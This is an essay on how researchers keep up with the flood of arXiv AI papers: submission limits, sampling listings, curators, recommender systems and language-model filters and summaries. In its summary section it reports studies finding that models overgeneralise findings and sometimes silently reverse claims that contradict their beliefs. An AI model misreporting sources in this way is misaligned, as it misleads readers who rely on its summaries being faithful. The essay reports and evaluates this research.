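In January 2026, arXiv also began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author; an academic email address alone was no longer enough. In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as saying the evidence has to be "incontrovertible". References to papers that don't exist would qualify. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research-integrity experts welcomed the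 ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The ban also catches only careless authors, and a paper with little substance but genuine references would pass.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month across all categories. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits do not. A submitter can also have no more than three papers in process at once, a rule that dates to 2024 according to the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). Boboris explains that human effort used to limit how fast anyone could write papers, and that AI has removed that limit. September's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every four or five papers. She calls the two-paper limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. The computer scientist Lemire (2026) points out in *Research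 paper overload* that arXiv relies on volunteer moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a small proportion of authors take up much of the volunteers' time, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. People who scan arXiv therefore see those papers late.

Avasthi, a biologist who has long promoted preprints, objects that the limit targets the wrong people. If a few authors cause the trouble, Avasthi argues, arXiv should deal with them. A paper mill, a business that produces fake or worthless papers for sale, can rotate the name of the submitter, while a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) likewise expects large collaborations to share out the submitting. October's record is only weak evidence for their view, because nobody knows how many papers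 would have arrived without the limit. The limit is also generous enough that about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach October's total.

Avasthi would rather see software check whether a paper's statistics can be recomputed from its data, and faster treatment for authors who attach their data and code. That would reduce noise, but she also wants scientists to post more small and unfinished results, such as a single figure or a failed experiment, which would add to overload. In 2021, The Scholarly Kitchen objected to a similar plan from a platform called Octopus, which proposed to publish each stage of a project separately, in eight kinds of article. It argued that time spent finding and reading papers would have to increase eightfold. The science writer Cutts (2026) favors fewer papers in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*.

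Conferences have also adopted limits. ICLR, one of the largest in machine learning, allows at most 20 submissions per author for 2027, and only one from an author who has never published at a major AI conference. Ginsparg found that new submitters account for most of the surge on arXiv, which gives some support to a stricter limit for newcomers. But newcomers are also the people that someone who scans arXiv broadly most hopes to discover.

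### Why a researcher might give it up

Scanning titles for an hour a day takes more than five working weeks a year. In that time, a researcher becomes superficially familiar with thousands of papers, and the evidence on noise suggests that this is less useful than it used to be. A specialist will probably hear about the few papers that matter within days anyway, from a colleague, a reading group or social media.

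Some well-known researchers have doubted the value of reading widely for reasons unrelated to the number of papers. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming described a very clever colleague at Bell Labs who was always in the library and "read everything". Hamming predicted that no discovery would ever be named after the man, because he thought that people who keep reading what others have done come to think as the others did. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) that researchers around the world read the same literature, so they tend to have the same ideas and risk duplicating each other's work. He also considers textbooks a more efficient way to learn than conference papers, most of which contain only one or two new ideas.

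Both were advising people who want to make discoveries, and neither was writing about arXiv's daily listings. Hamming also said that researchers need to keep up, mainly to find out what the problems are. Someone who tracks AI progress wants that kind of overview, so the objection applies less to a policy analyst or a journalist than to a scientist doing experiments.

Someone who relies on journals to sort the papers instead will miss some influential work. Lanu Kim's research, described in Scientific American, found that highly cited arXiv papers are increasingly likely never to appear in a journal.

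### Is a sample enough?

A person who wants to know where AI is going doesn't need to see every paper. Pollsters question a thousand people to learn about millions, and a person scanning arXiv might likewise learn where the field is going from a tenth of the listing.

Reading a random sample of titles works well for tracking a common topic. If 2% of 680 daily titles concern AI agents that use web browsers, a reader who looks at a random tenth, 68 titles in under six minutes, will see about 30 such papers a month. If the topic's share doubles, they will see about 60, which is too large a change to be chance. They would need to track the share rather than the count, because the count would double within two years even if the topic only grew as fast as arXiv.

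A new trend is much harder to catch. Clark's case that AI was getting better at writing kernels rested on five items spread over thirteen months. A reader who saw a random tenth of the papers would have had a 59% chance of missing all five and an 8% chance of seeing two or more, the minimum for noticing any pattern. Other kernel papers came out in those months, so the real odds were better, but a small sample is still least reliable early in a trend, when noticing it would be most useful.

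Sampling doesn't reduce the proportion of noise, either. If a third of the abstracts in a listing overstate their papers' results, about a third of those in the sample will too, and the reader still has to open the papers to find out which.

Most people don't sample papers at random. A tired reader starts at the top of the page and stops early. Asif-ul Haque and Ginsparg showed in *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv* (2009) that papers near the top of the daily listing collect more citations, partly because more people see them and partly because ambitious authors time their submissions to get there. Ranking software can replace this accidental order with a deliberate one. A reader who chooses by familiar names will see many papers from Google and Stanford, most of which they could have learned about from the press, and few from Zhejiang University.

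## Which routines and tools make scanning manageable, and what do they miss?

People who still scan arXiv cope with its growth by letting other readers, ranking software or a language model do some of the choosing. This saves time, but the more they delegate, the less likely they are to come across a paper outside their usual interests.

### The plain listing

An MIT PhD student who works on AI safety goes through a set of bookmarks every weekday, usually in under 15 minutes. The student starts with Twitter, where they follow almost only AI safety researchers and organisations, then checks the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. They finish with the new titles in arXiv's AI, machine learning, language and computer vision categories. On most days, at least one title looks worth opening.

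The routine dates from when X was called Twitter and the lists were presumably shorter. Three of those lists now probably hold about 680 titles. At five seconds a title, a reader can scan 180 in 15 minutes, about a quarter of the total.

arXiv's daily email makes scanning quicker by listing a cross-listed paper only once for anyone who subscribes to several categories. *I collected abstracts from 11,303 recent research papers on AI/ML*, a blog post about a home-made trend finder, suggests how much time this saves. Of the abstracts the blogger gathered from October and November 2025, 45.7% were in cs.LG, 45.1% in cs.AI, 27.2% in cs.CV and 23.8% in cs.CL. Those shares add up to nearly 142%, so someone who read the four lists separately would go through about 142 entries for every 100 papers, and removing the repeats would shorten the job by about 30%.

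The order of the list matters too. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) compared the first papers on three physics lists from 2002 to 2004 with those further down. They looked separately at papers that had come first by accident, because authors who time their submissions to come first tend to do so with their better papers.

| Physics list | Extra citations in first place | Extra citations if first by accident | Extra early downloads in first place | Extra early downloads if first by accident |
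|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 82% | 53% |
| High-energy theory | 50% | 38% | 61% | 44% |
| High-energy phenomenology | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |

These figures compare medians. A paper holds its position in the listing for one day, but papers that happened to get a good position still had more citations years later.

A follow-up, *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010), found a boost almost as large at the end of the two high-energy physics lists. Papers in the middle did worst, with a median of 6 citations in phenomenology, compared with 12 for papers that came first by accident. The middle also held more papers from Europe and Asia, because the American deadline fell late in the evening in Europe and during the night in much of Asia. Geography didn't explain the dip in citations, so readers were paying less attention to the middle.

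The high-energy lists averaged only 13 and 16 papers a day. Computer scientists may also have read differently, since about 85% of those who used the website in that period chose a page showing each day's papers in reverse order. Still, a tired reader of several hundred AI titles is unlikely to be more patient than a physicist reading 16. Anyone looking for work from outside the United States can start in the middle of the list, or at a different point each day.

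### Letting other people choose

Reading a newsletter such as Import AI takes much less time than scanning arXiv, and readers soon learn the interests of the person choosing the papers. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hosts a longer list called Daily Papers, where users submit papers and vote for the ones they like.

Curators on social media have a large following too. In *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 8,000 papers that such curators had shared between December 2018 and October 2023, and matched each with similar papers on nine characteristics. The shared papers had two to three times the median citations of the others. Some of that gap may reflect good taste, because curators can see merits that the nine characteristics don't capture. Either way, many other people will hear about these papers,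 so a reader who relies on curators will seldom learn of a paper early. Weissburg and colleagues also examined where the authors came from and urged curators to feature a wider range of topics, people and institutions.

*Paper Espresso* (2026) describes a system that summarises a daily stream of AI papers, and analyses 35 months of them. Papers that combined topics in unusual ways received twice the median number of upvotes, which suggests that voters like novelty. But voters could only upvote papers that someone had already put in front of them. Topics also faded quickly, with a median half-life of one month, so a reader who checks a popular list once a quarter will miss many of them.

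In *Keeping Up With AI Research And News*, Sebastian Raschka says that while he was a moderator for arXiv's machine-learning category from 2018 to 2021, he read the titles of the 100 to 300 papers that arrived each day, several times a week. He found plenty of interesting papers, so to avoid distraction he saves links in a list for each topic without reading them. Later he picks a handful himself to read over the week. By then, he says, about 95% of what he saved turns out not to be that important.

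He judges importance partly by his current project, so someone tracking the whole field would discard less and get more use from the unread links. Clark saw that his five items on kernels formed a trend only when he looked back through his archive, and a dated list of links with a one-line note on each would let that person do the same kind of search.

### Ranking by past votes

A recommender learns what a reader likes and sorts each day's papers accordingly. Scholar Inbox, a free recommender from the University of Tübingen, covers all of arXiv. *Scholar Inbox* (Flicke, Angrabeit and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

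The software first uses a language model to convert each paper's combined title and abstract into a list of numbers called an embedding. Papers on similar subjects get similar numbers. Scholar Inbox compresses each list to 256 numbers.

A new user adds their own publications, searches for authors, or picks papers from a map of about three million. The user then votes on more papers, mostly ones the system predicts they will like or can't classify with confidence, and the system retrains after each vote. The average user has 78 upvotes. Because that is a small sample of the papers a user might like or dislike, the system adds 5,000 random papers and treats them as disliked.

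It then has to stop the 5,000 from drowning out the 78. If a user has P upvotes and N downvotes, and there are R random papers, the weights are:

- each upvoted paper: 1/P
- each downvoted paper: SV/D
- each random paper: S(1 − V)/D, where D = VN + (1 − V)R

S sets the combined weight of all the negative papers, and V sets the weight of a real downvote relative to a random paper. With the standard settings, S = 5 and V = 0.8, one downvote counts as much as four random papers. For a user with 78 upvotes and few downvotes, one upvote counts as much as about 13 random papers.

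Finally, a simple statistical model called logistic regression finds the combination of the 256 numbers that best separates the liked papers from the rest. It gives every new paper a score between −100 and 100, and the daily digest lists the highest-scoring papers first.

On a dataset of 800,000 votes, the system's balanced accuracy was 78.3%. This is the average of its success rates on papers users liked and papers they disliked, so guessing would give 50%. An older method based on counting words reached 75.7%. Most of the 1,233 users surveyed were very satisfied, but people who dislike a tool rarely stay to fill in its survey. About 8,000 of the 23,000 registered users had been active in the previous 30 days. Users vote mostly on papers the system shows them, so these results provide little information about the good papers it ranked at the bottom.

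Ranking papers by a reader's past votes can hide important work on other topics, which is the main drawback for someone who scans broadly. If a policy analyst upvotes papers on AI regulation, a paper on writing kernels for Huawei chips will score badly, however much it matters to export controls. Flicke and colleagues acknowledge this "filter bubble" as a limit of ranking by content. In *Bursting Scientific Filter Bubbles* (2021), Jason Portenoy and colleagues found that an embedding model used by a popular scientific search engine did worse than their own method at finding authors whose ideas were both relevant and new to the user. Haque and Ginsparg had warned in 2009 that a scholarly site could do readers a disservice by concentrating attention on fewer papers, although they favoured personal rankings to counter the effects of list position.

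A recommender has one advantage over social media for finding work from outside the famous laboratories. Scholar Inbox ignores who wrote a paper, so it ranks papers from Zhejiang University and Google by subject alone. Readers can lose this advantage by asking for papers from particular institutions. *WisPaper* (2025) describes a feed that cuts each day's papers to between three and five, and gives "vision-language models from Google/DeepMind" as an example of an interest a user might enter.

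Newer recommenders are designed to keep up with readers' changing interests. *PaperFlow* (2026) describes one that updates a reader's profile from what they read. This helps once a reader has discovered a new subject, but they have to discover it some other way.

### Language models as filters

A language model can assess a paper's relevance from a plain-language description of the reader's interests. *Sci-Surf* (2026) first uses embeddings to select the most likely candidates from the day's computer science papers. A language model then compares a digest of each candidate with the reader's stated interests and ranks the papers. This should catch distinctions that embeddings blur, but papers dropped in the first stage never reach the model.

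The blogger with 11,303 abstracts ran into a related problem. A search for uses of language models in healthcare returned 621 papers, but about 70% of them were general evaluations that at most mentioned medicine as an example, because the search gave "LLM" and "healthcare" equal weight. The blogger noticed this only by reading through the results. A chart based on that search would have shown a healthcare trend made up mostly of papers about something else, with no sign of the mistake. The results improved a lot after the blogger had a small Claude model rewrite each query to stress the medical terms, and raised the similarity a paper needed to count.

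It is less clear whether models choose the papers people would. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), AI agents picked papers from 114 listed in an economics database. Their choices had a rank correlation of 0.24 to 0.29 with citations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and a weaker correlation with downloads. Citations also depend on fame and luck, so a model whose choices don't match citation counts may be finding neglected work or choosing badly.

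Judging quality is harder. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) paired experiment designs from published machine-learning papers with copies that had one added flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. A typical edit changed 2% of the text. Models got credit only if they picked the sounder design whichever version came first, so guessing would score 25%. The best models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored 78% to 79%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 43%. Their errors often came from choosing the flawed design because it looked more specific or more conventional.

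This suggests that a current model could help a reader decide which papers to distrust. Human checkers judged about 86% of the pairs valid, so even a perfect judge might have scored below 100%, and the researchers had removed pairs that were too easy. But a person scanning arXiv has only one version of each experiment, and a flaw is easier to spot with the sound version alongside.

### Clark's reusable skill

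In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, the text of his Oxford lecture, Clark describes handing much more of the work to AI. While preparing his essay on automated AI research for issue 455, he asked an AI system to find, with references, every time his newsletter had covered anything that looked like AI research and development. He says it did this "extremely well". He then had it read the references, most of them arXiv papers, extract the data and graph it on a dashboard he could explore.

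Clark turned the procedure into a skill, a saved set of instructions that the system can follow again, and told the system to "go and make 20 more graphs like these". It read a few hundred papers and made them. He recognised some of the graphs and could have asked for them himself, but others drew on papers or benchmarks he had never seen, and he read some of this new material. He now uses the skill to explore biology, picking the graphs that interest him and reading the papers behind them.

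The skill led Clark to work he had missed in ten years of reading, which a ranking based on his past votes might not have done. But he doesn't report how many of the graphs he checked or how many errors he found, and a system that ignored the papers' caveats would still produce convincing graphs.

Clark still works on the newsletter himself, although he thinks machines can "obviously do all of it". He does so because writing it keeps updating the record of his interests and taste, which he uses to direct the AI. Someone who copied his skill without a comparable archive would probably get more generic graphs.

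### How accurate are machine summaries?

Most readers will use a language model for something simpler, which is to summarise a paper they don't have time to read. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles, mostly from medicine. They counted a summary as too broad if it introduced any of three changes that the original didn't contain:

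- It dropped a limit on who or what a result covered.
- It turned a past-tense finding into a present-tense one.
- It turned a description into a recommendation.

One trial found that two doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for them.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. On full articles, summaries by the models tested had nearly five times the odds of making a broad claim as summaries by medical experts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Anthropic's Claude models did best, with no significant difference from the originals.

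A change of tense counts as an error because it can affect how readers interpret a claim. Participants in *Generics in science communication* (2026) took unqualified present-tense claims to apply more widely than past-tense ones. For someone tracking AI, the most likely harm is losing a condition on the result. "The method sped up training of two small models" becomes "the method speeds up training", which makes a minor result look like a trend.

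Newer models still make mistakes. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human raters preferred the human summaries for content and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but found those by GPT and Claude more fluent. The researchers also gave each model their own unpublished paper and asked for an abstract. Each of the five abstracts contained at least one error, and together they contained eight. GPT-5.4's abstract listed Claude as the model closest to the human summaries, when according to the paper it was GPT, and Claude's abstract named the wrong statistical measure.

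One of the study's checks measured only whether science papers supported the claims in their lay summaries, and all five models scored higher than people on it. The human writers had added background from elsewhere, most of it true. A reader who just wants to know what a paper says may prefer the models' summaries because they stay closer to the text.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found even fewer errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about papers on microbes and cancer without inventing or distorting anything, but they left things out more often than smaller models did. Omitting a condition that a result depends on can mislead readers as much as an invention.

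Models may also misreport papers whose findings are surprising. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with the models' beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported claims that contradicted its beliefs 67% of the time, 32 percentage points less often than claims that agreed with them. Some models reversed the claim without saying so. The gap nearly vanished on open questions at the frontier of science, where models have no firm beliefs. Models should therefore report most new AI papers fairly reliably, but they may misreport a paper that overturns textbook knowledge.

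One-line summaries save the least time. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that they varied greatly in length and could be harder to read than the abstract, which takes only a minute.

According to notes by Marija, who attended Clark's lecture, he advised reading the primary material and forming an opinion before asking a model. Her notes are second-hand, and she had Claude Opus 4.6 organise and clean them, but the advice fits the evidence. Someone who has already read the results can notice when a summary omits a condition. Nobody can do this for 20 papers a day, so it makes sense for readers to do it only for papers they intend to cite or act on.

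### A week at 15 minutes a day

The weekly routine below is an untested example. It assumes that the reader uses a recommender and a deduplicated listing of the AI categories.

| Day | Minutes | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 6 | Look at the top 20 titles in the ranked feed and read four abstracts |
| Monday to Thursday | 6 | Look at about 70 titles from the plain listing, evenly spaced and starting from a different point each day |
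| Monday to Thursday | 3 | Save up to three links, with a line on why each might matter |
| Friday | 10 | Open one saved paper, read its main results and limitations, and write two sentences on what it shows |
| Friday | 5 | Ask a language model what those sentences missed, and check its answer against the paper |

The reader sees about 280 unranked titles a week, which appear regardless of past votes or famous names. The ranked feed covers subjects the reader already follows. If the reader saves twelve links and reads one paper, eleven go unread, a share a little under Raschka's 95%, but they stay in the list with their dates and can be searched later. At least every other Friday, the reader should choose the paper from the unranked titles, even if the recommender has found something that looks more useful.
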